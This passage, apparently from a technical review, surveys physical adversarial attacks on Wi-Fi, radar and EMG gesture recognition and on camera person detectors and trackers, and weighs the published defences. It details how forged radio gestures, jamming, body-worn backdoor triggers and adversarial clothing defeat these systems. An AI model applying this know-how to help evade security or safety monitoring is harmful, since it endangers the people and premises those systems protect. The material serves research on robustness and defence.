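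*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes radio sensing as a way to control a smart home by gesture without the privacy concerns of cameras. Radio sensing also works in the dark and through some walls. But because the signals pass through walls, someone outside a house can use them to work out what the occupants are doing, so the gain in privacy is only partial. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that home security products based on Wi-Fi sensing are already on sale and that a Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11bf, now includes sensing.

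### A false gesture sent by radio

Early attacks on radar models were digital. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) fooled gesture models with and without access to the models' parameters. In an extreme case, they changed a model's output by altering only the padding, the filler around the frames that contain the gesture.

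WiAdv is a physical attack on Wi-Fi gesture recognition. The attacker's radio relays the Wi-Fi signal after changing its phase by

θ(t) = 2πf_D·t.

The receiver then measures the Doppler shift f_D as if a hand had caused it. The attacker can vary the shift over time to imitate features of a chosen gesture, and can add enough power to mask the user's real gesture. Zhou and colleagues chose the shifts by querying the model, without using its parameters. A simple search took at most 20 queries, and a more thorough one took about 53 on average.

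They tested the attack on their own copy of Widar3.0, a system that recognises six gestures with one transmitter and six receivers. In digital tests, the simple search found a working signal for 19 of the 30 possible changes from one gesture to another, and the thorough search found one for 28. The researchers then broadcast these signals while 15 volunteers performed gestures in three rooms. The system output the attacker's chosen gesture in 73.64% of cases with the simple search and 70.35% with the thorough one.

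These averages leave out the pairs for which the search found no signal. If those count as failures, the rates over all 30 pairs are about 47% and 66%, so the thorough search did better overall, although its average was lower. Turning other gestures into clapping was particularly hard, perhaps because a clap is shorter than the others.

The attack also worked when nobody was making a gesture, with success rates of 77.2% and 75.0%. This may be more worrying, because an attacker could send a false "open the door" command while the owner is out.

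However, the researchers had no relay that could receive and transmit at the same time, so they imitated one by connecting the attacking radio to the legitimate transmitter by cable and adding a short delay. The attack also succeeded considerably less often when its signal was 20 decibels weaker than the legitimate one, and a concrete wall alone can cause that much loss. The experiment shows that real radio waves can carry a false gesture, but it is weaker evidence that an intruder could send one from outside the building.

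### Interference that spoils any gesture

An attacker who only wants the system to fail can succeed with less knowledge of it. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents WiIntruder, an attack that broadcasts an interfering signal from a separate radio. The researchers optimised the signal on three models they had full access to, then used it against four others. Accuracy on 15 gestures fell to 9.2%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing.

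The same signal disrupted models that monitor breathing, verify a user's identity and locate people indoors. The researchers designed it without using any location model, so the attack seems to damage information that many Wi-Fi sensing models rely on. They allowed the signal to change the measurements by as much as a user's movement does, which may explain part of its effect. When they retrained the models on examples of the interference, the models detected more than 97% of it.

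Attackers can also hide the interference in normal network traffic. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 90.47% against activity recognition and 83.83% against user authentication.

The owner of a network may also want to interfere with sensing. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) considers a device that secretly uses a home's Wi-Fi to recognise what people are doing. The device calculates the state of the channel from a known signal at the start of each Wi-Fi packet. The paper's system makes the router distort this signal, without knowing anything about the device's model or when the device takes its measurements.

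On recorded data, this interference reduced every model tested to the level of guessing. In a live radio test, it removed more than half of the model's accuracy while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. The effect varied between activities, and one model missed almost every fall under interference that affected its recognition of running much less. A household that used this system to stop spying might therefore also disable a fall detector that relied on the same router.

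### Replaying a recorded movement

Kortz and colleagues used a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that can each reverse the phase of a radio wave. They trained a neural network to predict how each panel setting would change the victim's measurements, then searched for a sequence of settings that would reproduce a recording of a real movement.

The result differs from an adversarial example, which exploits an error in the model. If the panel reproduces a wave of the hand accurately enough, even a perfect model would label the measurement "waving", so training a better classifier would not solve the problem.

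The researchers tested this on a Wi-Fi system that recognised clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. The attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and learned the panel's effect either by using an eavesdropping antenna in the same room or by building a replica of the set-up in another room. The table shows how often the victim's model output the intended activity.

| Input to the model | Eavesdropping antenna | Replica |
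|---|---|---|
| The attacker's recordings of real movements | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| The panel's imitation | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| The imitation with its moments shuffled | 19.3% | 20.7% |

The model correctly labelled 92.0% of the victim's own recordings, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling removed the attack's effect, so the effect came from the pattern of movement over time. In the replica test, most of the loss came before the panel was involved, because the model recognised fewer than half of the attacker's real movements.

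The attacker has to place the panel near the Wi-Fi devices, and the researchers assumed that nothing else in the room was moving. They showed that the panel can make the system detect an activity in a still room, but did not test whether it can replace a gesture that somebody is making.

### Radio interference with a muscle armband

Muscle sensors are in contact with the body, but radio signals can still affect them. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, describes an attack on the Myo armband, whose unshielded wiring acts as an antenna. The interference enters through the amplifier, which responds to an input x with approximately

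A₁x + A₂x².

Suppose the incoming radio wave is x = B[1 + k·m(t)]·cos(2πf_c·t), where B is its strength, f_c its high frequency, m(t) a slow pattern chosen by the attacker and k the strength of that pattern. Squaring the wave produces the term ½A₂B²[1 + k·m(t)]², which changes only as fast as m(t). Filters remove the high frequencies, but this slow term remains and mixes with the muscle signal before the armband digitises it.

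Xie optimised the pattern with full access to the gesture model, EMGNet, which distinguishes seven gestures. Xie averaged the model's gradients over time, so the attacker did not have to match the timing of the user's movements. The table compares the pattern with random noise and with a fixed signal adapted from an earlier attack on brain-wave sensors.

| Interference | Accuracy at 1 m | Chosen label at 1 m | Accuracy at 3 m |
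|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | – | – |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| Fixed signal | 71.2% | 5.4% | 94.2% |
| Optimised signal | 58.3% | 25.2% | 86.4% |

Random noise alone caused more than half of the fall in accuracy at 1 metre. Optimisation made a larger difference when the attacker wanted the model to output a particular label, but the attack still failed about three times out of four. Most of the lost accuracy returned at 3 metres, though a stronger transmitter extended the attack's range.

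Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports the same accuracy, 58.3%, for two different transmitter powers. It also treats the effect of random noise as statistically insignificant, although a drop of 22.6 percentage points over 350 trials would be very unlikely by chance. The paper describes using both an existing dataset and a person wearing the armband, and it is unclear how many people took part. The attack is physically plausible, but its exact success rates are uncertain.

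### Copying someone's gesture password

A person can also try to fool a gesture system just by copying someone else's movements. In *Which One to Go*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this on a system that uses gestures in the air as passwords. A Leap Motion sensor tracked the user's hand and fingers, and software compared the movement with stored examples, allowing for differences in speed.

The researchers filmed 13 people performing eight types of gesture, including a swipe, a signature and the letters "abc". Four other people tried to copy the gestures. In one test, the imitators watched a video once and made five attempts. In another, they could watch it as often as they liked and made 10 to 15 attempts. Repeated viewing helped only slightly, and the researchers concluded that the gestures were difficult to imitate.

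A likely reason is that the system checked much more than the visible shape of the gesture. It used the position, direction and speed of each fingertip, and the angle and other features of the hand. An imitator can learn from a video that the password is "abc", but would have trouble copying all of these details. In a separate test, everyone wrote "abc", and the system could still tell people apart. Its equal error rate, measured at the setting where it wrongly rejects legitimate users as often as it wrongly accepts others, was 1.81%. The rate was 0.77% for signatures and between 2% and 6% for simple gestures such as swiping.

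The imitation test does not show how often an attacker would get in, because Xu and colleagues give only precision and recall curves, both of which they report were low for the imitators. They define precision as the share of accepted users who are legitimate, so a low value would normally mean that many impostors got in. Their conclusion makes sense if the curves instead count a successful imitation as a correct acceptance, but they do not explain this.

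Four imitators are also too few to represent skilled attackers, who could practise on their own copy of the system. Legitimate users' gestures also change over time, and error rates rose over the first ten days or so when the system relied on examples from the first session. Making the system more tolerant of these changes would also make imitation easier.

Wi-Fi systems can check identity as well. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) built one that identified legitimate users with 93% accuracy and resisted spoofers with 97% accuracy.

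### Reflectors worn on the body

A user can also attack a radar system by wearing a small piece of metal that changes the reflections from their body. Bi and colleagues used an aluminium reflector as the trigger for a backdoor in their gesture model. When someone wearing it pushes a hand forwards, for example, the model may output "pull". The reflector can be hidden under clothing, like the insulating squares in the coat designed to fool thermal cameras.

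To choose where to wear it, the researchers simulated radar reflections from a three-dimensional model of the body. The best position varied as the hand moved, so they looked for a single position g that would

minimise Σ_i φ_i·‖p_i − g‖²,

where p_i is the best position in frame i and φ_i is that frame's importance to the model's answer. A fixed reflector should be easier to reproduce than a nod or a sideways bend, since the wearer does not have to perform an extra movement. But the attacker must first get altered examples into the training data. Bi and colleagues consider this realistic because radar recordings are scarce and developers may have to collect them from outside contributors.

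An attacker can hide a person from a radar without access to its training data. In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) concealed a moving person with an array of rotating reflectors. The reflectors raised the signal level that the radar required before reporting an object. The method worked well with some radar settings and failed with others. It targeted the detection step rather than a gesture model, so it is more like wearing clothing that hides a person from a camera than like faking a gesture.

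## How far do laboratory results carry over to deployed cameras?

In 2026, Berlin's police installed AI cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station, to classify the behaviour of passers-by as normal or suspicious. The artist Simon Weckert responded with a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he made the pattern with the open-source software behind AdvTexture, the repeating texture from 2022, and tested it on YOLO detectors. His page does not list the versions or a success rate.

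In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) tried the shirt in front of a camera connected to a detector. The box labelled "person" disappeared when he held the shirt up and came back when he took it away. Repeating the test with a plain shirt held the same way would separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the body.

Weckert writes that his shirt's results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that nobody outside the police can check how the Berlin system would react to it. The system's manufacturer is also secret. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, however, describes a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems".

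### Thirty-one million digital tests

noRecognition, a project by the American security specialist Bill Swearingen, uses a trained model to generate patterns and improve them by trial and error. According to TechSpot, he said that he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, though this does not mean that any one pattern defeats them all. *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) describes the tests as digital and reports Swearingen as saying that beating a single model is "a solved problem" for him, but that he is still looking for one pattern that works across many.

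According to a blog summary of the project, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), only five of the 11 models detect people; four others locate faces and two match faces to identities. The blog also says one of the person detectors came from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, which conflicts with the description of all 11 as open source. In simulation, patterns covering the whole garment hid the person from this detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%).

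If that account is accurate, the test used the same model parameters as a real product, which is unusual. It did not include the camera's lens, image processing or alarm settings, or real cloth. The project compares its patterns with a solid black garment of the same size, a sensible control, but the blog does not give the control's result for this test.

Price writes in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year* that Swearingen's test models have the same architectures as those in Clearview AI, Axon body cameras and Palantir systems. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) infers from the open-source results that the patterns can also fool Axon cameras and devices running Clearview AI. But models with the same architecture can have different weaknesses, because their parameters depend on the training data, so this inference would have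 to be tested on those products.

### Tests on commercial products

Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media tested one pattern on a commercial system by covering a Toyota Yaris with it and driving past a Flock camera, a type that many American police forces use to track vehicles. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Neither TechSpot nor Jalopnik reports how many times the car passed or what the camera's software recorded. A car is also large and rigid, so the result is little evidence of how well a patterned shirt would work on someone walking.

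The most relevant test of clothing is the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. A reporter set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it with and without various garments. All the garments from two of the sellers prevented the alert. A program that recognises poses from a webcam still worked when she wore the garments, which would be expected if its pose estimator did not depend on a detector first drawing a box around the person.

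This test used a real product, including its camera, software and alert settings, but it involved only one person. The review doesn't state how often she repeated each walk or whether she tried ordinary clothes with busy patterns. The Squad X test with the Marines also used a real sensor, but the system was still under development.

None of the research or press accounts discussed here documents anyone using adversarial clothing in a crime or to escape a real search. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because if the clothing worked, the system would raise no alarm and investigators might have no reason to suspect its use.

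Sceptics have focused on the lack of such tests. In Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance*, the fashion researcher Jennifer Bell points out that hardly any of the products on sale have been tested in real conditions. The technologist Adam Harvey, who pioneered this kind of design, regards technical camouflage as a stopgap, because a software update can make it useless. Rachele Didero, founder of the clothing label Cap_able, similarly told The New York Sun, in *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, that her garments cannot work forever. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot quickly counter them.

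### Hiding a body and hiding a face

Press reports often describe clothing designed to fool person detectors as protection from face recognition. *This ugly AF t-shirt blocks facial recognition technology* (Yalcinkaya, 2020) is about a T-shirt that Xu, Zhang and colleagues had tested only on two general object detectors. Six years later, The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* still opened with the claim that the right garment can make readers invisible to face recognition software.

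Face recognition software finds a face, converts it into a list of numbers and compares these with the numbers for stored faces. A patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered, so the software may identify the wearer even if a person detector misses them. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when Cap_able presented clothes it had tested on YOLO, the face recognition company NtechLab responded that its technology worked anyway.

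The Mozilla review includes the reverse case, in which glasses that reflect infrared light stopped an iPhone from recognising the reporter's face, but the Imou camera still reported a human. Face recognition depends on person detection only if a system searches for faces inside the boxes that a person detector draws. In that design, a person the detector missed would also go unrecognised. Swearingen's patterns are designed to cause failures at several of these stages.

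Face recognition also shows a gap between laboratory and live results. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises on live systems and concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of those systems.

### From one system to another

Even among person detectors, an attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* reports that, in digital tests, a pattern optimised for YOLOv9 had success rates of 50% to 58% on three other versions of YOLO, 43% on Mask R-CNN and only 26% on a detector from the DETR family, which has a very different design. Optimising against several models raised the rates to between 70% and 80%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a camera uses could therefore improve their chances by optimising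 against several, but could not be sure that the unknown model resembles any of them.

The operator's settings also affect how well laboratory results carry over. In physical tests of the AdvSerial clothing, Huang and colleagues report that YOLOv5's average detection confidence fell from 84% to 39%. An operator who set the detection threshold below 39% would probably detect the wearer more often but also get more false alarms. Image resolution and compression also vary between cameras.

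The wearer also remains visible in the footage. A guard watching the screen would notice them immediately, and an investigator searching the recording later might too. But many operators install detection software because they have too much video for people to watch. If people review only the clips the software flags, they may never see the one in which it missed someone.

### From frames to tracks

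Most studies report the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. Suppose that share is 85%, which is close to the best physical results, and the wearer is in view for 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video. The chance of staying undetected throughout would be 0.85³⁰, or about 0.8%, if the misses were independent, and 85% if they were fully correlated, with the detector missing the wearer in either every frame or none.

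Real values lie between these extremes. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, until the wearer turns or an arm covers the cloth. Few papers report enough to estimate the correlation between frames. Zhou and colleagues do, although their "sequence-level attack success rate" is still a share of frames, averaged over videos. Their detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of the three-second clips. If misses were independent, the detector would miss the wearer throughout a six-frame clip about as often (0.862⁶ ≈ 0.41), so three seconds of video gave it the equivalent of about six independent chances to detect the wearer.

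An undetected clip matters most if one detection is enough to raise an alarm, but many systems require several. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how tracking software for self-driving cars handles this. The software stores each object's position and velocity and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. It then corrects the estimate using a detection that overlaps the predicted box. It starts a new track only after detecting an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, the recommended settings were H = 6 and R = 60.

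To escape the software once it is tracking them, a person has to go undetected for 60 frames in a row. If misses are independent, a detector that misses the person in 85% of frames has only a 0.006% chance of missing them in 60 consecutive frames, and even with a 98% miss rate the chance is only 30%. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack had to succeed in more than 98% of frames, which no existing method could achieve.

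Someone who enters the scene already wearing adversarial clothing has an easier task, because the software ignores isolated detections. The table shows the chance of avoiding an alarm for 30 frames under three possible rules, if the detector again misses the wearer in 85% of frames.

| What triggers the alarm | Independent misses | Fully correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.8% | 85% |
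| Three detections, in any frames | 15% | 85% |
| Six detections in a row | Over 99.9% | 85% |

Clustered detections help the attacker under the first rule, but scattered ones are better under the last because they hardly ever form a run of six. The same clothing could therefore fail against one system and succeed against another that uses the same detector. Predicting either result from a per-frame success rate also requires knowing the alarm rule and how detections are correlated across frames.

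Tracking can also create a weakness. Jia and colleagues designed a patch that removes the detector's box around an object and produces a false one slightly to the side. The tracker accepts the false box and calculates the wrong velocity, so its predictions drift away from the object. When the real box returns, it no longer matches the old track, and the software needs six more detections to start a new one. On 20 stored driving clips, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only removed the box.

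This was a digital attack on footage from cars. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a 2024 study extended printed-patch attacks to multi-object tracking, but attacks on tracking remain less common than attacks on detectors. The survey proposes five stages of testing, from digital tests on one model to tests with both ordinary and thermal cameras. Most papers cover only the early stages, and even the fifth does not require a test on an installed system.

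### Weaknesses in the tests

Physical tests usually involve very few people. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers wore the clothes at distances of 2 to 15 metres, a wider range than in many studies. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes 1 to 1.5 metres as "moderate distances". One of its settings had 20 trials, and even if all of them had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 83%.

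Counting images instead of people can make a sample seem larger than it is. The thermal study includes 3,600 images recorded over five hours, during which the success rate fell from 83% to 78%. This is useful evidence that the insulating material keeps working, but with only a few volunteers, it is little guide to how results vary between people. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports a recommendation that researchers account for height, weight, body shape and mobility aids. Volunteers also often follow a set routine in front of a camera whose position they know, which someone in a crowded station could not do.

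The target models are often old. Weckert lists three papers as the basis for his shirt: the AdvTexture study, the one by Zhou and colleagues, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025). The main targets in these papers were YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the newest of which dates from 2018.

The way researchers select patterns and count successes can also affect the results. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), the researchers made shirts only from the ten patterns that had worked best in digital tests. They calculated the success rate as

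(N_clean − N_patch) / N_clean,

where N_clean and N_patch are the numbers of objects detected without and with the pattern, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The formula compares totals and does not follow individual people through a video. If the detector missed a wearer but drew a false box elsewhere, the two errors could cancel out.

Failed attempts are probably also under-reported. Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* is a rare account of two ideas that did not work, including an attempt to hide a person with small squares of coloured duct tape. The researcher had left both out of the forthcoming paper on the project.

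*REAP* (Hingun, 2023) describes small physical experiments as proofs of concept that cannot rigorously measure how effective an attack is. Simulations allow many more trials, but the paper criticises earlier ones for assumptions such as a patch always facing the camera squarely. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) argues that researchers have made broader claims than their tests support. It cites Thys and colleagues, who suggested that their printed patch showed a possible weakness in real security systems. Its main concern is for people who rely on such claims to avoid surveillance, because clothing that fails to hide them may put them in serious danger.

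## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models with no special protection. Developers can add software that removes suspicious patterns from the image, or train the model on attacked examples. Tests of these defences can be misleading if the researchers use only patterns designed for an undefended model, because an attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation. In a simple adaptive attack, the attacker looks for the pattern P that will

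minimise L_attack(P) + α·L_defence(P).

L_attack is high when the detector finds the person, L_defence is high when the defence works against the pattern, and α sets their relative weight.

The two aims can conflict. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a defence that uses a diffusion model to neutralise patches. When α was 0.5, YOLOv3 reached an average precision of about 76 even without the defence, so the adaptive patches were much worse at hiding people. With the defence, average precision was above 90 for one type of patch and above 84 for another, although some patches still evaded it.

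A defence can also appear strong because it deprives the attacker's software of useful gradients. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022) warn in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* that attackers can get around this kind of protection. A convincing test therefore includes attacks that average the gradient over many variations of the input, or that don't use gradients at all.

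### Finding and removing the pattern

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences, using 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. Nine of the defences offer no formal guarantee, and most of these try to locate the patch and remove it. They differ in how they recognise one:

- SAC and NAPGuard use a second model trained to find patches. They depend on new patches resembling those in the training data.
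- Local gradient smoothing (LGS) assumes that patches contain unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and smooths the areas where it finds them. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are hard to predict.
- NutNet and DIFFender use image-generating models to find areas that differ statistically from ordinary images.

Without a defence, the patches reduced the detectors' average precision for people to 30.7. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, and the other six raised it to between 56 and 72. NutNet was among the fastest, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

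Some of the trained models performed very poorly on unfamiliar patches. SAC's average precision on one type was only 4.2. Retraining on a larger and more varied collection raised this to 71.3, even though the collection did not include that type. The same retraining raised the score of Ad-YOLO, another patch finder, only from 18.3 to 22.4. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also identifies unfamiliar patches as a weakness of existing defences.

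Zheng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that easily bypassed SAC and bypassed LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD remained largely effective, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. The researchers attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness, both of which make gradients hard to use. A different attack might therefore succeed. Jedi's resistance to adaptive patches is easier to trust, because an attacker who makes a patch more predictable also makes it less effective.

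A defence may also have to run on a camera or other small device. For this setting, *PatchBlock* (2026) proposes cleaning the image on the device's main processor while the detector runs on the graphics processor. Its tests include person detection.

### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it on a particular input. This includes patches made by an attacker who adapts to the defence.

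*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with a set of horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it blanks out each side in turn and runs the detector on the other. A small patch lies entirely on one side of most lines, so some of these partial images contain none of it. If the detector finds an object in a partial image that it missed in the full image, ObjectSeeker adds the object's bounding box to the results.

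An object is certified if, for every allowed position of the patch, at least one partial image without the patch still produces a good enough box. The attacker cannot affect that box, whatever they print on the patch.

Depending on the detector and the image collection, the method certified only 12% to 23% of objects against a square patch covering 1% of the image and placed anywhere over the object. It certified 35% to 68% against patches far from the object. Average precision on ordinary images fell by about one point. These figures cover many kinds of object as well as people, and the method guarantees only that the detector will produce a correctly labelled box overlapping some part of the object. Certification requires the object's true position, so an operator cannot tell whether a particular person on camera is protected.

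ObjectSeeker offers a guarantee, but it was less accurate than NutNet, which offers none, when Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch. Average precision was 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. They also report that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it has to handle.

Other certified methods guarantee a warning instead of a correct output. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to some inputs that earlier methods could not certify, including ones that the model mislabels even without a patch.

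### One set of clothes against nine defences

A pattern that covers most of the body does not fit the assumption that a patch is small. In their October 2025 study of adversarial clothing, Zhang and colleagues first tested patches of increasing size on Faster R-CNN with a defence called feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits the unusually large values that patches tend to produce inside the network.

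The width of the standard patch was 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person. In a box 200 pixels high and 80 wide, such a patch covers about 12% of the area. Against patches of this size, the defended detector had an average precision of at least 53, compared with 37 for the undefended one. When the researchers made the patch 1.5 times as wide, enough to cover about 26% of the same box, an adaptive patch removed the benefit of the defence entirely. Patches designed for the undefended detector still left average precision above 60, so a test without an adaptive attack would have missed the failure.

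For the clothing, the researchers optimised a texture on a virtual body with the method behind AdvCaT, but didn't require it to look like camouflage. They shifted the texture slightly at random during optimisation to allow for tailoring errors and differences in body shape. They made four outfits, each with a shirt and trousers. One was designed to attack the undefended Faster R-CNN, one an adversarially trained version, one the version with FNC, and one all three.

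The table shows the results for the first outfit and the combined one. In the digital test, lower average precision means a stronger attack. In the physical test, the attack succeeded if the detector failed to box the wearer accurately enough with confidence above 0.5.

| Defence | Method | Average precision, combined texture (digital) | Attack success, outfit for undefended detector (physical) | Attack success, combined outfit (physical) |
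|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images with faint adversarial noise | 11.1 | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC | Limits large values inside the network | 3.7 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS | Suppresses areas with sharp changes | 1.2 | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | Filters areas by entropy and sharp changes | 0.8 | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
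| APE | Finds and limits unusual internal values | 0.4 | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| UDF | Adds a protective frame trained against patches | 1.7 | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Fills in areas with high entropy | 17.2 | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | Finds and removes patches | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training shows most clearly why adaptive tests matter. The adversarially trained detector missed the wearer of the first outfit in only 5.5% of images, but missed the wearer of the outfit designed to fool it in 76.6%. Its success against the first outfit shows that poor filming conditions were not why the other detectors failed.

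Zhang and colleagues designed adaptive textures only for adversarial training and FNC. The combined outfit defeated the other seven defences even though it was not optimised against them, so an attack aimed at one of them might do even better. The results changed most for IDBD and LGS, which stopped the first outfit about three times out of four but usually failed against the combined one.

Body-covering patterns are harder to defend against, probably because a larger pattern gives the attacker more pixels to optimise and a model trained to find compact patches may not recognise a shirt as one. For all four outfits, attack success rates were exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence, which suggests that the two defences removed little or nothing. When Huang and colleagues tested their AdvSerial clothing, NAPGuard flagged it in only one of 525 real-world images.

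Even if a defence finds the whole pattern, removing it also removes most of the person. Zheng and colleagues found that with larger patches, defences located the patch more accurately but were worse at restoring detection of the person. ObjectSeeker has the same limit, since any partial image that leaves out the clothing also leaves out nearly all of the wearer.

Some defences also made detection worse when the texture was harmless. With a random texture on the virtual clothes, the undefended detector had an average precision of 88.5. Adding UDF lowered this to 73.3, and adding SAC lowered it to 48.5. A system using either defence might therefore miss more people who wear busy patterns.

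The physical test was small, with two actors, both at least 178 cm tall, turning in a circle in front of the camera. The percentages are consistent with 128 images per result. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences worked best from the side, where the camera recorded less of the pattern. The physical tests covered only one detector, Faster R-CNN. In digital tests on FCOS, a detector with a different design, adversarial textures reduced average precision to below 7 against every defence.

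These results do not rule out adversarial training as a defence against clothing. The detector had trained on noise of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method designed to protect detectors from physical attacks. Training on many different clothing textures might work better, though the attacker could optimise against the retrained model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) proposes a defence against both patches and clothing.

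### Using more than one frame

Video gives the defender extra information and can also speed up a slow defence. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a system that searches for patches only in selected key frames. It uses the 200 strongest responses in the network's first layer. These responses formed a single cluster in 86% of images with a patch, but more than three clusters in about 80% of ordinary images.

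Themis covers the suspicious areas and checks whether the detector's output changes. In a preliminary test, covering them raised the detection rate for objects with patches from 17.9% to 72.8%, while the rate for ordinary objects fell slightly, to 97.4%. For the frames in between, the system estimates how the image has moved and shifts the suspicious area to match. The full system raised average precision from 3 to 66 and needed 1.08% more hardware. Han and colleagues report that the method also works against adaptive attacks. However, it relies on the patch producing a compact cluster, which a pattern covering the whole body might not do.

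Other defences check whether a model's results are consistent over time. *FlyTrap* (2025) tests two of them against an attack on cameras that automatically follow a target. One, PercepGuard, often flagged the basic version of the attack. It flagged a refined version in only 2.8% of cases on average, below the 5% false alarm rate that earlier research reported for ordinary tracking.

The other check, VOGUES, raised the alarm more often. In this test, it compared the tracker's box with the closest box from a separate object detector. The attacker therefore had to fool both models in many successive frames, and the attack did not fool the detector reliably enough to do that. Such checks may be more useful if the second model is hard to fool with the same pattern, but a better attack on the detector could still defeat them.

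Attacks can also work against detectors that combine frames. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, which detects objects in three dimensions using several cameras and previous frames. In digital tests on driving footage, it largely resisted earlier attack patterns, whose effect varied from frame to frame, but AdvSerial, which they had optimised over sequences of frames, still suppressed detections.

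### Training on natural and unnatural movements

Patch removal does not help against altered movements, but developers can train a skeleton model on such movements with the correct labels. This often reduces accuracy on ordinary movements, perhaps because many of the altered ones are unlike anything a person would do.

Diao and colleagues, who developed the BASAR attack, tried to avoid this loss with mixed manifold-based adversarial training (MMAT). The training minimises

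L = μ_c·L_c + μ_on·L_on + μ_off·L_off.

L_c is the model's error on unaltered movements. L_on is its error on altered movements that stay on or close to the motion manifold, and L_off is its error on altered movements that don't have to. The three weights add up to 1. The movements used for L_on look natural, so they work like extra training data and should improve accuracy. Those used for L_off are stronger attacks and should improve robustness.

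The researchers generated the altered movements with either BASAR or SMART. The table shows the SMART version's results on the HDM05 collection. "Withstood" is the share of movements that resisted 200 steps of a SMART attack with full access to the model. TRADES is an established adversarial training method designed for images.

| Model | Ordinary training: accuracy / withstood | TRADES: accuracy / withstood | MMAT: accuracy / withstood |
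|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2% / 0.6% | 85.8% / 65.8% | 91.0% / 62.3% |
| MS-G3D | 94.4% / 1.5% | 90.0% / 84.3% | 93.8% / 84.8% |
| SGN | 94.1% / 22.6% | 91.2% / 36.5% | 93.9% / 48.4% |
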